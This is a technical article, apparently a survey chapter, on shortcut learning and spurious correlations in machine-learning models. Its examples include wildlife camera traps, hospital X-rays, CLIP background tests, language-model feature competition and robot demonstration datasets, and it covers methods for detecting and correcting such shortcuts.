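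Moving between continents is much harder. An "adapter" is a small set of trainable layers added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. With an adapter trained on Serengeti images, CLIP was right on 84.8% of other Serengeti images, but on only 27.5% of the American images from one group of cameras and 16.2% from the other. Background explains only part of this drop, because the two datasets contain largely different animals. But the Serengeti training also made CLIP worse at recognizing animals elsewhere, since without it CLIP was right on 39.1% and 34.7% of the same American images.

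Santamaria and colleagues' model, WildIng, is designed to rely less on pixels. A vision-language model describes the animal in words, and WildIng compares both the picture and this description with ChatGPT's descriptions of each species. Its accuracy was 50.1% and 40.0% at the two groups of American cameras. Most of that accuracy came from the image model it builds on, which scored 46.7% and 37.2% alone, without any African training. The result also depended heavily on which language model wrote the species descriptions. With text from three other language models, accuracy was below 30% at the first group of cameras and below 23% at the second.

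The newest regional systems do considerably better on species they have trained on. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (November 2026) tested one on 27,678 images from new sites in three African countries. The system uses MegaDetector, a detector trained on millions of images from many projects, to find the animal, and a separate classifier to name the species. It was right 90.1% of the time, with only small differences between desert, savanna and woodland. Two models trained on the same regional data to find and name animals in a single step scored about 55%, mainly because they found no animal in about a quarter of the images. SpeciesNet, a global model, scored 53%. It found nearly all the animals but often gave only a broad label such as "bovidae family". When it did name a species, it was right 94% of the time. Low accuracy at a new site can result from missed animals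 or overly broad labels, as well as from shortcuts.

Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, found that performance in Britain still dropped on images from other sources. His classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.99 on cropped images from its own archive, while the full system scored about 0.84 on images from other contributors. Macro-F1 gives every species equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Training on 42,719 cropped images gave almost exactly the same result on the outside images as training on a tenth of them. Starting from a newer base model helped more than adding training images, at least on the main test set.

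Conditions can change over time even at a single camera. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a biological version of CLIP, on 546 cameras. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them but between 50% and 80% at another 162. At 20 cameras they examined more closely, it averaged 75.8%. When they trained the model further on each camera's past images and tested it on later ones, the average fell to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to scarce, unbalanced data and to shifts in backgrounds and species over time. A training method designed for unbalanced data raised the average to 82.2%.

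Poor pictures also lower accuracy. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) tested four small vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They were between 11.5 and 22.3 percentage points less accurate on camera-trap images than on clear photographs. The accuracy of BioCLIP, an older model, fell from 89% to 71%. The paper attributes the drop to blur, darkness and partial views, because it was similar whether answers were scored by species, genus or family. That is reasonable, but a misleading habitat could also cause errors at all three levels. Cropping tightly to the animal slightly lowered the four models' accuracy, so the surroundings seem to have helped more often than they hurt.

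### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues studied the same kind of transfer with their 158,323 chest X-rays. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there but 0.717 at NIH, and the network trained only at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there but 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Because each network was trained on data from only one hospital, neither could have learned that one hospital had more pneumonia than the other. The drops must have other causes, such as different patients, different labeling or shortcuts within a hospital. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained, though Indiana had too few pneumonia cases to reveal a modest drop.

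The network trained on both hospitals could use the difference between them, and in practice its performance fell more in Indiana than its AUCs suggest. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose a threshold at which the network would catch about 95% of the images labeled as pneumonia. They then counted how many of the other images it classified as free of pneumonia.

| Test images | Images without pneumonia that the network cleared | Share of flagged images that showed pneumonia |
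|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 70.6% | 27.9% |
| Mount Sinai only | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| NIH only | 23.4% | 1.5% |
| Indiana | 23.0% | 1.3% |

On the pooled images, the network looks like a useful screening tool that could spare doctors from reviewing most healthy cases, but in Indiana it would send them more than three-quarters of those cases. The rarity of pneumonia there explains much of the low figure in the last column, but not the low share of images cleared.

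A network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. Zech and colleagues divided 100 of the NIH X-rays into 49 regions each. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The metal markers were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. The hospital also accounted for more of the variation in the network's extracted features than pneumonia did.

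The experiment that varied the pneumonia rates gives the clearest evidence that networks also used the hospital to diagnose. Whenever the rates were unequal, the networks did significantly worse in Indiana than at the two training hospitals. In the version with 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the correlation between hospital and disease was only 0.22, because pneumonia was rare in the dataset as a whole. But the hospital was still a strong clue, since learning that an image came from NIH lowered the odds of pneumonia about fiftyfold.

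Testing a model at another hospital would not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is often visible in NIH images labeled with that condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see than the collapsed lung. The network might do well at every hospital that treats the condition the same way and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

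### Animals on usual and unusual backgrounds

CLIP and its successors learned from very large collections of web images, which cover far more places than 20 cameras or two hospitals. They also were not trained to predict a fixed list of labels. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that tests designed for ordinary classifiers therefore do not directly apply to them. But objects and backgrounds are still correlated in web images. For example, most photographs of polar bears show snow.

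Wang et al. (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP depends on such habits. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share nature observations. One group shows the animals against common backgrounds and the other against uncommon ones. An earlier version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024), gives these results for one CLIP model choosing between 1,000 labels:

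| Animal | Common background | Accuracy | Uncommon background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | water | 93.6% | earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

Wang et al. found similar drops across CLIP models but only a limited effect on models trained on ImageNet. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the problem.

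Critics doubt that the test isolates the background. A vulture in a tree has a different pose from one in the air, and a flamingo in the sky shows its wings. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) notes that the dataset's makers chose the uncommon backgrounds by looking at where CLIP did badly. Many of the animals in the uncommon group are camouflaged, while some in the common group appear on a plain white background. The dataset also contains duplicates and images with no visible animal. Choosing the groups by CLIP's mistakes weakens the comparison with ImageNet models, since any two models make somewhat different mistakes.

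Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, checked which part of each image had led to CLIP's answer. They grouped similar patches of the image, hid one group at a time and measured how much the answer weakened. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. But the background was the main influence in only 6.2% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.3% of those on uncommon ones. In most of the errors, CLIP confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

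This method may undercount the effect of the background. When an animal looks almost equally like a jaguar and a cheetah, dry grass behind it could determine which one the model picks, even though the animal itself would still contribute most to the answer. Agarwal and colleagues would then count the error as a confusion between similar animals. Similarly, color decides the answer in the cow example only because the shape is uncertain.

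Tests that keep the animal the same avoid much of this difficulty. The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP classified 88.3% of the water birds correctly on water but 70.1% on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Agarwal and colleagues ran a broader test, using an image-editing model to place animals and objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing artifacts can make an image harder to recognize, but they alone would probably not affect the classes so unevenly.

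CLIP does depend on backgrounds, though probably less than CounterAnimal suggests. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues than simple classifiers trained for the task, and that larger versions did better. Models that answer in sentences can make a related mistake, reporting objects that are not in the picture. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies links between objects and backgrounds as an important reason for this. The animal tests described here used CLIP-type models and vision-language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest models of late 2026 would do.

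### Why a model takes up one correlation and not another

Many features of a photograph correlate with the label, and a model uses some of them much more than others, partly because their correlations are stronger. In the pneumonia experiment, the networks relied more on the hospital as the difference in disease rates between hospitals grew.

What a model learns also depends on how hard the label is to read from the core features. If the cameras moved closer, so that shape was right 95% of the time, a camel-like shape would favor "camel" by 19 to 1. The probability that such a shape on green ground was a camel would rise from 0.39 to 0.76. The best rule switches from color to shape once shape is right more often than color, which is right 86% of the time. This fits the hospital experiments by Compton and colleagues, in which adding data from a second hospital often hurt the detection of pneumonia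 but rarely that of an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

A model can also depend on a style feature because it learned that feature first. During training, each example changes the model in proportion to its remaining error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. At the start, that probability is about 0.5 for every picture of a cow or camel. Once the model has learned the color, it is 0.86 for typical pictures and 0.14 for the rest, so the average remaining error is

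0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24

This is about half of the initial 0.5, so the pressure to learn the shape has also fallen by about half. If color predicted the animal perfectly, that pressure would eventually almost disappear, even if shape also predicted it perfectly.

Experiments in 2026 measured this kind of competition in language models. The researchers used 37 properties of a text, such as whether it was in Spanish or English and whether it was code or prose. For each pair of properties, they trained a classifier on data in which both predicted the label perfectly. For example, one class might contain only Spanish code and the other only English prose. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see which property it had learned. In this example, the classifier was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model further trained on the task, and it sorted the texts by language.

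Across 663 pairs, a single number for each property predicted most of the results:

preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The classifier's preference for property A over property B is the average log-odds it gives to the class indicated by A when the two disagree. Each property has a strength that works like a chess rating, so the difference between two strengths predicts which property wins. When the researchers left one pair out and calculated the strengths from the others, they predicted the winner of that pair correctly 92.4% of the time. Language and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn another property that happened to occur with them. In a 27-billion-parameter model, these weak properties were stronger, especially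 harmful advice.

The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations without changing the model. For these, there is a fairly simple explanation of why one property wins. Suppose property A shifts the average activations by u in one direction or the other, and property B shifts them by v. The two training classes then lie at u + v and −(u + v), and a simple probe measures how far a text lies along the line between them. A text on which the properties disagree lies at u − v, so its score is

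(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

The probe therefore tracks whichever property changes the activations more. The same argument could apply to images, where the ground often fills more of the picture than the animal does. Zech and colleagues found that hospitals explained more of the variation in their network's features than pneumonia did, which is consistent with this argument.

Training the whole model further gave less predictable results than training a probe. A property's strength under one method was only weakly related to its strength under the other. When two properties were about equally strong, about 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every text, and repeating a run on the same data sometimes changed which property the model learned. For some pairs, the result also depended on how the properties were combined. A model trained to separate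 confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad texts from hesitant, happy ones learned confidence.

Stating the intended property in the instructions usually moved the further-trained model toward it but hardly affected the probes. These experiments used texts written by a language model and correlations that were perfect by design, so the exact strengths may not carry over to ordinary data. However, the ranking was fairly stable across models. The ranking from further training correlated at between 0.82 and 0.92 with those from four other language models.

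## Finding the dependence when the place was not recorded

Pictures labeled "cow" and "camel" can link animal and background even if nobody recorded where they were taken. Developers who suspect such a link have to check separately whether the dataset contains it and whether the trained model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs and tested whether each relied on ten wording patterns that hinted at the label. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

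### Label rates and backgrounds

Image files often carry other information about their origin, such as the date, image size or camera model. The easiest test of a dataset is to group the examples by each of these fields and compare how often each label occurs in each group. If photographers in the pasture country and the dry country used different makes of camera, 90% of the pictures from one make would show cows, compared with 10% from the other.

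The file header of a hospital X-ray can hold hundreds of fields, including the scanner model, but public collections tend to leave these fields out. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) noted in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* that the largest public radiology datasets did not include details of how staff had acquired the images.

A field that predicts the label is a risk only if the model can recover it from the input. *Data AUDIT* (2023) therefore scores each field on its utility (how much information it gives about the label) and its detectability in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) applies the same kind of audit to images, text and tables. In every dataset it examined, it found potential shortcuts related to how the data was collected. For the fields it flagged, it often estimated that a model exploiting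 them could lose more than 0.2 in AUC in the worst case.

When the files contain no useful metadata, developers can hide the subject of each picture and train a classifier on the rest. In the two-country pool, a classifier trained on the ground alone identifies the animal 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the mask follows the animal's outline, however, the classifier can still recognize a camel by its shape. A high score can also occur when location isn't the cause, for example if cows seek out green ground wherever they live.

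### Holding a suspected cause fixed

If the place is the only connection between label and style, the two should become independent once the place is fixed. Researchers can test a suspected cause by measuring the correlation before and after they take it into account. The correlation that remains is called the partial correlation:

ρ(Y,S given C) = (ρ(Y,S) − ρ(Y,C) × ρ(S,C)) / √((1 − ρ(Y,C)²) × (1 − ρ(S,C)²))

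For the two countries, the numerator is 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0, so the country explains the whole link. In the version where cows graze near water, the overall correlation is 0.80 and the partial correlation is 0.31, so something other than the country must also connect the animal with the ground.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses this test on AI agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. In one of its datasets, ALFWorld, agents act through text commands in a simulated household. Agents that visited the fridge first succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.62. The common cause was the type of task, since agents that had to cool something tended both to visit the fridge early and to succeed. With the type of task fixed, the correlation fell to 0.03.

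Using a significance level of 0.05, the researchers confirm a correlation as spurious if it is statistically significant at first but indistinguishable from zero once the suspected cause is held fixed. For categorical data, they shuffle the data 1,000 times to see how strong an association chance alone produces. They also correct for the number of pairs tested, because otherwise about one unrelated pair in twenty would look linked. If the remaining association has a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, they flag the pair as "partially spurious", because another hidden cause or a real effect may be involved.

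This rule is lenient when there is little data. Another dataset has only 81 recorded shopping sessions, so a remaining correlation of 0.2 would pass as zero. The researchers therefore add a second check, in which they replay or rewrite the records with the suspected cause held constant, and keep a pair only if both checks agree.

When nobody recorded the cause, the study uses a proxy, which is a recorded variable that the hidden cause influences. An imperfect proxy can leave much of the correlation in place. Suppose developers guess the country where each cow or camel picture was taken and are right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the animal or the ground. Holding their guess fixed lowers the correlation between animal and ground only from 0.72 to 0.49. Even guesses that are right 99% of the time leave a correlation of 0.10, which developers could mistake for a real relation between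 cows and grass.

We can guess the place from the images, because images from one scanner often cluster together. But a country guessed from the color of the ground is just another measure of the style, so holding it fixed would remove the link between animal and ground, whatever caused that link.

The study's evidence is also weaker for hidden causes than for recorded ones. In one example, the researchers hold an agent's exploration pattern fixed and report that it still correlates with success, which is impossible because a constant cannot correlate with anything.

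### Testing in places the model has not seen

Developers can find out whether a model uses the link by testing it on pictures from a new place. They don't need to know where the training pictures came from, as long as the new ones came from somewhere else. Using this test, Beery and colleagues found that error more than doubled at unfamiliar cameras.

The result depends on which new place developers choose. A model that judges only by the ground would be right 86% of the time in a second pasture country, the same as in the training pool, so the test would not reveal the dependence. In the semi-arid ranching country, where most animals are cows but little of the ground is green, it would be right 14% of the time. Developers therefore need to test in several new places, preferably ones where the suspected link is weak or reversed.

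Medical developers have often skipped this step. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used based on its maker's internal validation. Its performance fell substantially when independent researchers tested it on outside data. As with the X-ray networks trained at a single hospital, this drop alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut.

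### Matched test sets and the hip fracture study

Matching can isolate the effect of particular causes, but it requires a record of them for each test example. In the cow example, developers would pair each camel from the pasture country with a cow from that country, and each cow from the dry country with a camel from that country, giving 100 cows and 100 camels from each. On these pictures, a model that used only the ground would be right 50% of the time, while one that used only shape would still be right 80%.

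Badgeley and colleagues did this with 23,557 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They had five facts about each patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen) and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, department, technician and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. They used three-quarters of the images for training, and no patient had images in both the training set and the remaining quarter.

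Of the 19 patient and hospital variables, 15 were associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four on at least one scanner. Models could also predict each of the 19 from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for the priority of the order.

The model predicted fracture itself from the image with an AUC of 0.78. Patient variables alone did about as well, at 0.79. Hospital variables alone, which describe the circumstances of the X-ray, did better, at 0.89, and adding the image to them brought no improvement.

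To find out what the image model was using, the researchers built several test sets from the 207 test images with fractures and roughly equal numbers without. For the matched sets, they used the chosen variables to compare each fracture image with every non-fracture image, then repeatedly picked the most similar one still available.

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
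| All test images, no selection | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (the 95% confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58). The researchers conclude that it had predicted fractures indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables. If they had matched only on age and sex, as a cautious team might, they would have concluded the model was sound.

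The model was fairly weak, however. The researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and passed them through a network trained on everyday photographs. They then reduced its 2,048 features to ten numbers and trained a simple classifier on those. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten, so the classifier had little other information to use. Only 572 training images were labeled as fractures, and software had taken those labels from radiologists' notes. A better network might well have learned to detect the fractures.

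An Australian model by Gale and colleagues seems to have detected fractures without depending mainly on the recorded variables. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on its test results, its AUC was 0.99 with both random selection and full matching. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but a model that depended mainly on those variables would have scored lower with full matching. Gale's model had about twice as many training images, of which 12% showed fractures, and people had partly checked the labels. It also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution.

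Hidden reliance on these variables can also mislead a doctor who combines the model's score with what they already know about the patient, because they would count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both together, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86.

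### Changing one feature at a time

If developers can name a suspicious feature, they can change it in individual examples and see whether the model's answer changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the markers on two chest X-rays. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the procedure for text, including the search for suspicious features.

Their main dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences. Each pair's label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers showed a language model 5,000 training examples without labels and asked it for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. The model had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so that they could check it on every example.

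This produced 625 candidate patterns, of which 172 remained after the researchers removed faulty and duplicate ones. They then split the examples into two parts and kept a pattern only if it was significantly associated with a label in both. They selected ten of the remaining patterns. One was a negation, such as "not" or "never", in the second sentence, which multiplied the odds of a contradiction by 2.86.

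The test of whether BERT and RoBERTa used a pattern relied on examples that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the relation. In a manual audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. The table shows five of the ten patterns, with the average change in the probability of the suggested label.

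| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
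| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong link in the data need not affect a model. But the average change of 7.4 points was about as large as for some patterns that passed, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. RoBERTa's results are more convincing, because for the three patterns that only BERT used, the effect on RoBERTa was below 3 points in all three training runs.

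As a control, they applied the method to film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method found words such as "superb" and "stupid", and none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. BERT may still have relied on words of praise, because a rewrite that keeps the review positive presumably replaces "superb" with another compliment, which BERT can use just as well.

The method also cannot determine whether a feature is spurious. On a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. More usefully, six of the ten patterns on this dataset involved words for religion, race or sexual orientation. These patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, although the method was not given those annotations. A simpler search for single words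 strongly linked to the label found only insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their code cannot express a topic or a writing style, so the search misses shortcuts based on either. A rewrite can also change more than the intended pattern, in which case the measured effect is an upper limit on the pattern's own effect.

### When nobody has named the feature

Explanation methods, such as heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an answer, may not reveal a shortcut that users don't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation on models they had trained to use a shortcut. The explanations were ineffective when users did not know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heat maps also wrongly indicated shortcuts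 in models that used none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some methods, based on comparing explanations for models with and without a shortcut.

The 2026 paper *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested a more systematic use of heat maps and then tried to correct the models. Its five datasets included Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. The researchers used images from two hospitals. Images from one had a pink color cast, and those from the other were more purple. In the version with the stronger link between hospital and diagnosis, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the metastases from the other. The researchers used 800 images for training and 200 for validation.

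A network trained in the ordinary way classified 99.0% of the 200 validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images from each hospital, its accuracy was only 55.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. The network's two validation errors were the only two images from one of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, but someone who didn't know which hospital each image came from would see only an excellent overall result.

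The researchers used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to recover the missing hospital labels. SpRAy makes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps, so that a person can look for groups in which the model used a shortcut. It worked almost perfectly on artificial images of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. It was much less reliable on the other datasets, and it gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. In one of those five, only 20% of the images it assigned to a rare group belonged there.

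Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand, with the advantage of knowing which shortcut they were looking for. For the stronger hospital link, SpRAy yielded no usable labels. It separated out images with a black bar, which happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue and was a different spurious correlation from the one the researchers had built in.

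Poor detection limits correction, because four of the five correction methods in the study need to know which group each image belongs to. In the weaker version of the hospital link in this table, 98% of the metastasis images come from one hospital, while the healthy tissue images come equally from both. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups.

| Method | What it does | Stronger link, true hospital | Weaker link, true hospital | Weaker link, SpRAy labels |
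|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 55.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | retrains the last layer on equal groups | 63.2% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to groups with high error | 72.6% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| P-ClArC | removes the hospital's direction from the network's features | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.5% |
| RR-ClArC | penalizes sensitivity to that direction | 81.3% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
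| CFKD | adds edited images labeled by a teacher | 78.7% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

With the true hospital labels, three of the methods gained about six points on the weaker link, but with SpRAy's labels they gained only one or two. CFKD needs no group labels and had the best average in six of the nine dataset versions. But its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The rare groups had only eight training and two validation images each, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

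### When label and place coincide completely

Holding the source fixed and matching on it both require at least a few examples whose label differs from the usual one for their source. In the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues built, the source determined the label, so the formula for the partial correlation gives 0/0. Matching is also impossible, because neither source has both sick and healthy patients to pair.

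If the files record the source, a table of label rates by source exposes the problem immediately. If they don't, cloudy lungs and the lettering on the markers are both just features that correlate with the disease. Developers can edit the markers and learn that the model uses them, but they need medical knowledge to decide that it shouldn't. CFKD can reportedly correct a model even without a record of the source, but only because its teacher can tell which edited images still show the disease. Without such a teacher, developers need new images from a place that has both sick and healthy patients.

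## Changing the data so that place no longer predicts the label

Place affects both an image's label and its style, and removing either effect is enough to remove the correlation that place creates between them. Developers can remove either effect by collecting new data. If they have to use existing data, they can reweight the examples to imitate removing the effect on the label, or alter the images to imitate removing the effect on style.

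### Crossing every class with every place

Collectors can remove the arrow from place to label by deciding in advance how many examples of each class to take from each place. In the two-country example, they would photograph 500 cows and 500 camels in each country instead of whatever animals they came across. The ground would no longer predict the animal, even though one country is much greener than the other.

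The collectors might struggle to find 500 camels outside zoos in the pasture country, and a zoo might keep its camels on sand. Ground and animal would then be correlated within that country, despite the equal numbers. To prevent this, the collectors would have to choose the ground as well, which removes the arrow from place to style.

Household objects, unlike camels, are easy to move and photograph in different places. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on the worker's phone specified a room, a camera angle and a way to turn the object, chosen at random from four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations. A worker might have to photograph a teapot on its side in a bedroom. ObjectNet has only about 160 pictures per class, too few to cover all 600 combinations, but random assignment still makes class and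 room independent, apart from chance variation.

The workers took 95,824 pictures, and the researchers discarded about 48% of them. Many workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Each picture took about a minute and a half at $10 an hour, so wages alone came to roughly $24,000 to get 50,000 usable pictures. Some correlations remained, since people hold certain objects more often than others and some objects are hard to pose at odd angles.

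ObjectNet is only a test set, so it can expose shortcuts but not prevent them. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet on the 113 classes the two datasets share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Further training on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class raised one network's accuracy from 29% to only 50%.

It is less clear how much of the drop came from backgrounds. The researchers ranked the four rooms by a network's accuracy on each class and found an average gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms. Comparing the highest and lowest of four noisy measurements exaggerates the gap. With about 40 pictures per class in each room, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 to 15 points.

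*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objected that the networks had received whole scenes with several objects, although their task was to name one. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), showing them the isolated object improved performance by 20–30%. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) attributed this improvement to background bias. But isolating the object also removes clutter, and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) noted that ObjectNet's pictures are more cluttered than ImageNet's.

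How the background affects recognition also depends on the network. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the backgrounds of its test images with plain gray. Most networks did worse without the background, but the strongest ones did better.

### Robot demonstrations from many laboratories

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Developers often train policies on demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. In the pooled data, the laboratory affects both the task, which determines the correct movements, and the camera's viewpoint, which is a style feature.

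In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open robot dataset. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one collection. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went for a Coke can instead. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different collections.

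The researchers model such a dataset as an equal mixture of sub-datasets. Within each one, the factors that matter for the task (u), such as the instruction and the object's position, are independent of the factors that don't (v), such as the viewpoint. This is the common-cause graph, with the sub-dataset as C. They measure the strength of the link by normalized mutual information:

2 × I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v))

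Here H is the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a value is. The result is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two sub-datasets with no tasks and no viewpoints in common, it equals

4 / (C_diversity + 4)

where C_diversity is the sum of four entropies, those of the tasks and the viewpoints in each sub-dataset.

The viewpoint identifies which of the two sub-datasets a demonstration came from but gives no other information about the task, so I(u;v) is 1 bit. The entropy of the tasks in the pool is the average of their entropies within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which sub-dataset a demonstration came from. The same holds for the viewpoints, and substituting these values gives the formula.

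If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, C_diversity is 0 and the link is at its maximum strength of 1. If each records four equally common tasks from four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, so C_diversity is 8 and the strength falls to 4/12, or about 0.33. The mutual information is still 1 bit because the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory, but knowing the laboratory now only narrows eight possible tasks to four.

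Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for overlapping sub-datasets, but it is wrong for the cows and camels. The bound is 0 because both animals and both ground colors occur in both countries, but the actual value is 0.42. Overlap does not remove the link if the proportions still differ.

### More variety can help or hurt

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. The ten tasks differed in where the bowl started. They built pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of viewpoints, then tested the policies with bowl positions from one sub-dataset and viewpoints from the other.

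The researchers trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions; MiniVLA; and π0, which was pretrained on large robot datasets. All three failed completely when the sub-datasets were narrow and far apart. They began to succeed when the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. More variety in bowl positions also helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instructions to indicate what mattered. The policies stopped relying on the viewpoint before they learned to do the task reliably, so a low success rate alone does not prove that a policy is using a shortcut.

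The researchers deliberately chose viewpoints near the point where the policies' behavior changed. The experiments therefore show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a real dataset needs.

Increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a different viewpoint for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success in the swapped test to zero. The dataset looks more varied, but the viewpoint now identifies the task exactly. The normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task rises from 0.46, with five tasks at each of two viewpoints, to 1.

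The background can become a clue to the task by accident. This happened in one Open X-Embodiment collection from Berkeley, where people's activity changed the background over time while the tasks also changed.

### Bridge demonstrations on a real arm

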